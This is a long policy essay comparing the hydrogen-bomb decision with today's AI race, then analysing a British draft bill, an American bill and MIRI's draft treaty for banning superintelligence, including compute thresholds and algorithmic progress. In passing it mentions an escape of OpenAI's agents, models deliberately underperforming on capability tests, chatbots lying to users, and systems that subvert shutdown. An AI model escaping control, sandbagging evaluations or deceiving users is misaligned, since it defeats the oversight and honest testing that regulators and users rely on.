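That Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted to respond by building the "super", a bomb that would use an ordinary atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), to consider the proposal, and they met on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer as chair.

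Deuterium is cheap, and a designer can keep adding more of it, so the committee saw no limit to the bomb's power except the difficulty of delivering it. Members expected it to be some hundreds of times more powerful than existing bombs. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but the only way to be sure a design worked was to build and explode it. None of the eight members present supported an all-out programme, though the same report recommended studying how to produce more fissile material and called for atomic weapons for use on the battlefield.

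They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted to renounce it unconditionally. They wrote that the super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. To the argument that the Russians might build it, they replied that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used a super, reprisals with existing atomic bombs would be "comparably effective".

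In a separate opinion, Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, and that the United States could still retaliate with atomic bombs if someone cheated.

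Both groups accepted that a rival might build the weapon but denied that the United States would then have to do the same. A country threatened by a new weapon needs some defence against it, and the United States already had a defence.

The commissioners voted three to two against a crash programme, but the military chiefs wanted one. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, the officials said yes, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. No one asked Moscow to join the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

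Teller's original design turned out not to work, but in 1951 he and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did. The first test, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. In March 1954 an American test contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee record a yield of 14 megatons, when the designers had expected 2 to 8, and "very serious problems" with the fallout. Three months after the test, the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the super.

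Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, started work on it in 1948, well before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin, who would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. That counts heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example. But Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet fusion test and then caught up without serious danger, because it had so many more atomic bombs. Both men can be right. Truman did have a choice, because the United States would probably have been safe if it had waited, even though the Soviet Union would probably still have built the bomb.

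Whether a rival's work on superintelligence justifies building it depends on which danger a government fears. If it fears that China will build a system nobody can control, building another one is no defence, and it would do better to put the effort into stopping the Chinese project, by treaty or otherwise. If it fears that China will build a system that obeys Beijing and can defeat a nuclear arsenal, the advisers' argument fails, because existing weapons would not be an adequate reply. "My country must not lose" is a serious argument only in this second case, where the technology works as intended. Fermi and Rabi could also count on detecting a weapons test from abroad, whereas a large training run produces no comparable signal.

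### What AI leaders say

Musk has made this excuse plainly. In June 2025 he told an audience of start-up founders that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. That December he said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). By the following August he was saying that his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore could not make sense of his reason (*Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, 2026).

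Other leaders say they would stop if everyone did. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He answered "I think so". In a World Economic Forum discussion the same week, Amodei wished the world had five to ten years to prepare. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it would be very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. In February he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

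Amodei also said at Davos that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was "very confident" they could work it out. By his own account, then, only the foreign rival prevents a slowdown, and the leaders of American companies could resolve the competition between them. They would need government help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, as Amodei points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

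In that essay, published in September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg did not want Meta slowed while it was trying to catch up, which is what models of races predict for a laggard. By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first is a version of "someone else will build it". The other two are reasons to build AI even if nobody else would, so a treaty that stopped China would not necessarily persuade him to stop.

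### Leaving and staying

On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Others had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, but in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that this time senior colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed the warning. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who had accepted that the race was happening and only tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Two weeks earlier, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, whatever its intentions.

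A month later, in an open letter published by Transformer, Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He rejects both the argument about China and each American company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally, because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build AI safely. He says safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and would like some of these researchers to join it.

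The companies' standard reply predates Bengio's letter. In its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". George's colleague makes the same argument to him. It is most convincing when applied to staff who could stop a dangerous release or who do research that every developer can use, and much less so when applied to someone who makes models more capable and hopes the safety team will manage the risks.

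Coxon's resignation is some evidence for Glover's spirals. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged in the days that followed, and how calls from company heads for a slowdown increased it further. The resignation may not have caused those calls. Amodei published his essay three days after it, but he gave other reasons for writing, chiefly the speed of recent progress and the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer.

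Staff can also stay and say what they think. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind publicly backed Sanders and Casar's ban while still employed at those companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Scholz said the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

### What to do if the excuse fails

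A company that says it would stop if the others stopped should at least support a ban that binds everyone. Its argument gives it no reason to oppose such a law, and it wouldn't lose any ground in the race by supporting one. If it lobbies against the law anyway, its real reason for building must be something else, such as profit or a belief that the danger is small. Those may be good reasons, but the company should have to defend them openly.

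Refusing to take part is more demanding, and the case for it is strongest for researchers who make AI more capable, are hard to replace, and think the danger is high. Someone who develops ways to inspect data centres or catch deceptive models has less reason to quit, because that work would be useful even under a ban.

It is harder to say when a country should stop alone. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, but it had nuclear weapons and didn't think it needed biological ones as well. An American halt to superintelligence research would be reasonable if the lead over China was long enough to allow negotiations, or if the danger was so high that even winning the race would probably end in disaster. Otherwise, a government that halted permanently with no idea what its rival was doing would seriously risk its citizens' safety.

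The excuse mostly holds when a rival is known to be building such a system, the rival's system would probably remain under control, and no other defence would work. It barely holds when the system would probably kill everyone no matter who built it. Under a national ban, American companies could not use the excuse about each other, since no domestic competitor could lawfully do the same work.

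## How a ban could be written as a criminal offence

A national ban needs an offence that prosecutors can prove and that engineers can recognise before they commit it. Legislators in Britain and the United States have each proposed one. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the British text, wrote it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full draft dates from May 2026, and Alex Sobel presented the bill on 8 September, so Parliament's version may differ in detail.

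### The British bill

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system to human intelligence. It fits what Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome, that such a system would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon that a country could wield.

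Judges are used to questions about national security, and under this definition they wouldn't have to decide what intelligence is. But a narrow program that could only break into military networks might count as a superintelligence. Criminals already circumvent the police, so the definition's scope depends heavily on what "serious damage" means. The draft also doesn't make clear whether a system has to be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. An earlier proposal that Sobel promoted was narrower, covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The May draft doesn't require autonomy, so a system could count even if a person was directing it.

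A court can do little about a superintelligence that has already defeated the police. Most of the draft therefore deals with "precursors", of three kinds:

- Resources are measurable inputs, and must include compute. Large suppliers would have to record who their customers are and report any suspected crime.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring enough money to buy infrastructure or hire staff, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.
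- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The only one on the list so far is automating AI research itself.

The Home Secretary could add to each list by regulation.

Clause 7 creates two offences. The first is intentionally doing something designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitating includes any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, so someone who deliberately trains a model to be better at hacking without human help would be guilty even if they had no interest in superintelligence. It is no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was a sideline to other research. A company would therefore have no defence if it wanted to cure cancer or to stop a less careful rival from building a superintelligence first.

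The second offence is reckless disregard. The prosecution has to show that there was a substantial risk that the work could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, and that the defendant ignored the risk or went ahead despite it when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Clause 8 makes both easier to prove. The court presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. If the developer broke a relevant rule on precautions, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data, that is enough to show recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

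The court must also consider any extra precautions the developer took to prevent a superintelligence, but not those meant to manage one. For example, a company would get no credit for training its model in a sealed bunker.

ControlAI's draft is stricter than the usual English standard. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to burn itself out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because a person is normally reckless only if they were aware of the risk. The draft partly restores the older rule, under which someone who never thought about an obvious risk could be guilty. But it compares defendants with people who have the same knowledge, which avoids the unfairness of judging a child as an adult. It seems reasonable to expect an AI laboratory to think about a danger that its field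 discusses constantly.

Clause 14 creates a separate offence for automated AI research. A company commits it by intentionally letting AI systems set or shape the goals, designs or methods of such research, unless a person has approved them before each material stage. In judging precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such wording for automated research. A manager who approved a hundred machine-written research plans in one morning might therefore keep the whole programme legal. The drafters could easily fix this, and they should, because automated research is the only means of speeding up AI development that they thought dangerous enough to name.

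An individual could get life imprisonment for any of these offences, or for deploying or operating a superintelligence. Anyone who took part in another person's offence would also be guilty, unless they could show that they didn't intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same formula, which seems modest for an offence that could lead to human extinction. The court could add a daily fine for as long as the offence continued.

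After a conviction under clause 7, the court would have to confiscate the relevant models, training data, source code, hardware and research records, including backups. It would then order their destruction unless investigators needed them. But a conviction may take years, and anyone with access can copy a model long before then. The draft therefore lets the Home Secretary stop dangerous work straight away, for up to six months at a time, even if nobody has broken the law.

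The proposed Act contains some plain mistakes. The clause that sets fines for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, so on a literal reading the offence has no penalty. The Act would also come into force after three months, while the Home Secretary would have six months to create a scheme that protects developers who report accidents. Until the scheme existed, a laboratory that accidentally discovered something alarming would have a reason not to report it.

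The bill is very unlikely to become law without government support, because bills from individual MPs seldom get enough parliamentary time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is considering narrower national-security measures instead.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by two alternative tests. The wording of both differed between the announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September and the bill, which followed on 23 September. Sanders and Casar's summary also worded them differently from the announcement. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill.

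| Version | Compared with people | Or able to |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Overthrow human governments, or do dangerous things such as subvert shutdown commands |
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Bill, 23 September, as Stan describes it | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

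The differences matter a lot in a criminal law. A system that equals people at a broad range of tasks would be illegal under the summary, but legal under the bill as Stan describes it unless it beat people at most tasks. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. The sponsors seem to have raised the threshold, which was wise.

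The summary's wording resembles that of S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, that would have set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The bill defined "superintelligence" as AI that could work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself to escape human control. The bill required all three conditions, whereas in Sanders and Casar's summary the comparison with people was enough, so the summary's definition would cover even a system that could do nothing without a person's instructions.

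Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. If the bill bans any system that can deceive people, it bans the chatbots already on the market, since they sometimes lie to their users.

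Prosecutors might rarely need to prove that a system was a superintelligence, because a company that trained a large model without permission would be breaking the law whatever the model could do. The bill would first pause all development above a set amount of training compute until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release.

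The maximum sentence is 20 years. Companies face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the business. The sponsors' summary applies the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules, so prosecutors could act before a banned system existed. But the summary doesn't specify what a defendant must have known or intended, which the British draft covers at length.

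Casar responded to the worry about harmless work by saying that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Some critics in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry that foreign companies would carry on. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

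The bill has poor prospects in Congress, and it would also normally need the signature of Donald Trump, who said the day before its release that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

### Whether the sentences match those for nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar's comparison with nuclear penalties holds for one American statute but not for the most relevant one.

The statute that fits is section 832 of title 18 of the US Code, which sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for helping a terrorist organisation, or a state that sponsors terrorism, with a programme to build nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. But the same section allows a life sentence for developing a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

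Section 2122 of title 42, the general ban on private nuclear weapons, forbids anyone to knowingly take part in developing or making an atomic weapon without authority, inside or outside the United States. Under section 2272, the sentence is at least 25 years and can be life. The minimum sentence for building an atomic bomb is therefore longer than the maximum for building a superintelligence, which the sponsors think could destroy humanity. They would have to raise the penalty considerably to match the one for nuclear weapons.

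The British draft is closer to its nuclear counterpart. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for developing a nuclear weapon. It also covers anyone who knows or has "reason to believe" that they are helping another person make one. ControlAI's recklessness offence therefore has a partial precedent in nuclear law, though a nuclear weapon is far easier to recognise than a step towards superintelligence.

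Longer prison sentences might not add much deterrence. An executive who could face 20 years is already taking a large personal risk, and the likelihood of being caught probably matters more than another five years. The stronger reason to match the nuclear penalty is that it would lead courts and foreign governments to take the crime as seriously as the ban's supporters do.

### What the draft treaty leaves to each country

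The first article of MIRI's draft treaty applies to governments. In the version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, each government that joins promises not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), or try to, and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. It also promises not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The stated reason is that nobody knows how much more progress would produce ASI. Later articles specify those activities, partly by setting numerical limits on training.

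Article I creates no criminal offence for individuals and sets no sentence, so each government would have to pass its own criminal law, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must do for chemical weapons. Britain did so with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Sobel's bill could serve as the equivalent law for an AI treaty, which it would also require the British government to seek.

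If two countries defined the crime differently, a company might legally build a system in one that would bring a prison sentence in the other. For example, Britain might ban systems that threaten its security while the United States bans systems that outperform people. Britain's draft also excludes activities carried out wholly abroad, whereas the American ban on atomic weapons has no such exclusion. Under the British draft, a London company that moved its engineers and computers to another country could still be guilty if a substantial part of the organising happened in Britain, but it would probably not be guilty if it moved its management as well. A treaty would need a common definition, or at least a common minimum, before governments could rely on each other's courts.

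### A model that unexpectedly learns to hack

Suppose a company trains a large general model for office work. Halfway through training, a routine test shows that the model has become far better at cyberattacks and can now break into well-defended networks without human help. Nobody planned this, but the company finishes the training and puts the model on sale three months later. The model could do a lot of damage, but it couldn't defeat a government or disempower humanity.

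Under the British draft, the company has probably committed no offence when training begins. It did not design the work to improve hacking, so the offence of intent doesn't apply. Recklessness is harder to rule out, because the court must presume from the improvement that there was a substantial risk all along. The company would then have to argue that a reasonable developer would also have gone ahead. That argument should succeed if the company had taken every required precaution and had no warning.

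After the test, the company has a warning, which the court must take into account under clause 8. Carrying on without a serious attempt to remove the skill would probably be reckless, and under the draft, each day it continued would be a new offence. The executive who decided to go on could be guilty, and so could an engineer who saw the results and kept the training run going. A company that stopped and reported the result might have some protection under the self-reporting scheme. A company that had rewarded the model for successful break-ins from the start would have committed the offence of intent on the first day.

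Selling the model would not in itself be a crime in Britain, because the ban on deployment applies only to a finished superintelligence, and the model isn't one. The Home Secretary could order the company to withdraw it, and the maximum sentence for disobeying would be two years.

In the United States, when the company broke the law would depend mainly on whether it had permission. If it started a large enough training run during the pause, it would break the law on the first day, even if the finished model turned out to be weak. After the pause, a company with a charter and an accepted plan could train the model legally, but it would break the law if it sold the model three months later without approval.

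It is less clear that the new hacking ability would be an offence in itself under American law. The sponsors' summary lists "unauthorized cyberattacks" among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the new agency would supervise, which suggests that removal would come before punishment. Roll Call's examples of banned precursor characteristics do not include hacking. Prosecutors might also have to prove that the company knew about the ability. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man owned a rifle that had been modified to fire automatically, and the Supreme Court held that he was guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun only if he knew it could fire that way. Courts often read a similar requirement into criminal laws that don't state one. On that reasoning, a company that never tested its model would be better off than one that did, unless the law also required testing.

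The company cannot breach the treaty, because only states are parties to it. Its government would breach it by permitting a training run that the later articles forbid. A government that knew nothing about a run would be hard to accuse of permitting it, at least if it had made a serious effort to look. The accusation would be much stronger if inspectors then told the government about the hacking ability and it let the company carry on.

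### Would the definitions survive a trial?

Sanders and Casar compare AI with "human" performance without specifying which human. If they mean an average adult, the best models of late 2026 already do better at programming, translation, mathematics and many written exams. If they mean the best expert in each field, those models still fall short in much ordinary professional work. The change from "a broad range" to "most" helps the companies, but it requires somebody to count tasks, and there is no agreed list. Each side's lawyers could divide human work into whatever categories suited them.

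The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise switch off one ability and sell the rest. But if a company released a lawful open-weight model and a stranger then published an easy way to make it capable enough to reach the threshold, the model would become illegal even though the company had done nothing further.

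American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The rule required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. A court deciding whether a system could disempower humanity would have to imagine the attempt and guess whether it would succeed, which is surely harder. The rules on permission would be much safer from this challenge, because a company knows whether it has a charter.

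British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and they accept broad standards in serious crimes. In 2004 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim that manslaughter by gross negligence was too vague, in a case about two doctors whose patient had died of an untreated infection. A jury could judge recklessness in AI in much the same way, but standards of competent practice are less established in AI than in medicine. If all the leading laboratories take the same risk, a defendant will call their staff to testify that a reasonable developer would take it.

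Proving what a system can do before it does it is harder still. No safe experiment could show that a model would defeat the British army, so prosecutors would have to rely on simulations and expert opinion, and a capable model might deliberately do badly in the tests. ControlAI's draft partly avoids the problem by letting prosecutors rely on precursor skills such as hacking, which testers can measure much more easily than the ability to overthrow a state. British inspectors could also run their own tests without revealing the contents to the company.

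But the draft is unclear about the baseline for measuring an improvement. It defines a material improvement as a "meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" for a skill. A new model starts training with no skill, so on a literal reading, a start-up that trained a model no better at hacking than products already on sale would have made a material improvement. If the baseline is the best existing model, the start-up would not have made one, but a hundred companies could then each build a model as dangerous as the leader's. The drafters should specify which baseline applies, because the presumption of risk depends on it.

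The offence of intent is the greatest threat to harmless work. Security companies train models to break into their clients' networks to find weak points before criminals do. If such a model works without meaningful human direction, deliberately improving it is a crime under clause 7, and the clients' consent may not help, since intended benefits are no defence. A company that trained a trading program to earn money on its own could have the same problem. The draft's list of dangerous technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", so a model that designed cars by itself might also be covered.

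ControlAI tried to limit the burden on developers. The rules on precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary must give Parliament evidence that they go no further than necessary and review that evidence at least every six months. The definition of manipulation also excludes persuading people to exercise their right to free expression. But the requirements for proportionality and regular review don't apply to clause 7, which carries a maximum sentence of life. Security companies would have to trust prosecutors not to charge them, and many would probably move abroad or drop the work.

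A licence for defensive research would remove much of this danger, but it would also give some companies legal access to the skills that the law treats as warning signs. The drafters could also rely less on judgments about capability and more on the size of a training run, which a company can calculate before training begins.

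## Limits on computing power and on research

Drafters who don't want inspectors and courts to argue over what a model can do usually limit the compute used to train it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but a developer can't be sure what a model can do until after training. The developer knows beforehand roughly how many operations the training run will take, because it has to reserve chips and budget for electricity.

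### Chips in place of uranium

Nuclear controls likewise rely on materials that inspectors can measure, such as plutonium, because they can't measure a government's intentions. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. Both materials take large, expensive plants to produce, and nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium, highly enriched uranium or a similar material.

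Like nuclear material, AI chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and smugglers have to transport them. They are also scarce, and for now developers need thousands of them. The supply chain has bottlenecks at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory used with the chips. Algorithms are harder to control, since one may fit on a sheet of paper.

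The comparison between nuclear material and computing power is weakest on how much a builder needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough, a reduction of one third after eighty years of work. The computing power needed for a given AI ability falls by more than a third every year.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

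MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 sets four limits:

- Anyone may train a model freely up to 10²² FLOP. Above that, the developer must report the run in advance with its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from general data.
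- Nobody may keep AI chips with the combined capacity of more than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") together outside a monitored site.

The post-training limit mainly concerns models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can only limit how far people improve them, so the draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training. This rule would have blocked some important work, such as the reasoning model R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by post-training an earlier model, V3. The usual estimates for the two models imply that this step used several times the computing power the limit allows.

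Developers could also understate their operation count by using lower-precision arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a developer might want to count each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. The draft counts the operations both ways and uses the higher total.

The limit on chips fits the limits on training. In practice a training run might achieve 40% of an H100's peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen chips would then manage

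16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that speed, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency, and get 7.3 days and two years. By either estimate, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could secretly cross the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to cross the upper one.

If a hundred such clusters in separate basements could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 18 days, with hardware that cost about $50 million in 2025. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for that with standard methods. The draft forbids linking clusters to get around the limit and restricts research into methods that would make slow connections good enough.

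These limits are low. If an H100 rents for two or three dollars an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 to $2.1 million, and a run of 10²² costs $14,000 to $21,000. A graduate student with a decent grant could afford the smaller run, which would require inspectors from two governments. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Under the draft, officials could presume approval for kinds of work they consider safe, and they would probably have to do so often.

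### Where existing models fall

Most of these figures are outside estimates, because companies seldom publish their own.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ESM3, a protein model (2024) | 1 × 10²⁴ | Just over the ban |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Over the ban |
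| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Over the ban |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Over the ban |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Over the ban |

The upper limit would therefore stop developers from repeating work they did in 2023. Scher and colleagues chose it to leave a margin below the level they considered dangerous, and they cite arms treaties that also set limits below what states already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The draft also needs exceptions for models such as ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins. Its developers would have needed special permission from the treaty's technical body, which can authorise larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

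Other proposals set their thresholds higher, and most of them only require reports or precautions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. President Biden's order that October required companies to report very large training runs. The European Union's AI Act and California's law SB 53 impose safety duties above a compute threshold. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposed an outright cap. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold than California's.

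| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | Six-month pause |
| Biden's order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ | Report to government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Testing and risk management |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | Ban |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Safety duties |
| MIRI, 2025 | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 10²⁵ | Regulation of large developers |

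The computing limits in the two bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's ban would allow every model in the first table, while MIRI's would allow only the two oldest.

### How a fixed limit wears away

As methods improve, developers need less compute to get the same ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the common estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Chips also give about 30% more computation per dollar each year, so the price of 16 H100-equivalents would fall from $500,000 to about $135,000 in five years.

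The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and looks mainly at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced a newer estimate. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good the methods are. Based on three families of Meta's Llama models, *k* is estimated at 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The three families gave very different values of *k*, so the plausible range runs from no saving to fiftyfold.

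MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the model that reached each level with the least computing power, and it includes gains from post-training. Developers who are catching up can train on a better model's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained that way, which may explain part of the gap between their estimate and MIRI's. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size are held fixed.

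| Saving per year | Factor saved after five years | Years until a 10²⁶ model needs only 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 10 | 9.8 |
| 3 times | 243 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 7,776 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | About 1 million | 1.7 |

Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the computation required falls by a factor of three each year, then in five years 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in about two years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, they would need 23 days.

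Negotiators could keep lowering the limits, and the draft lets the technical body's director lower them immediately for thirty days in an emergency. But they could not keep falling for long. If the computing power needed for the same result fell to a third each year, the allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to a single chip in two and a half years to keep pace.

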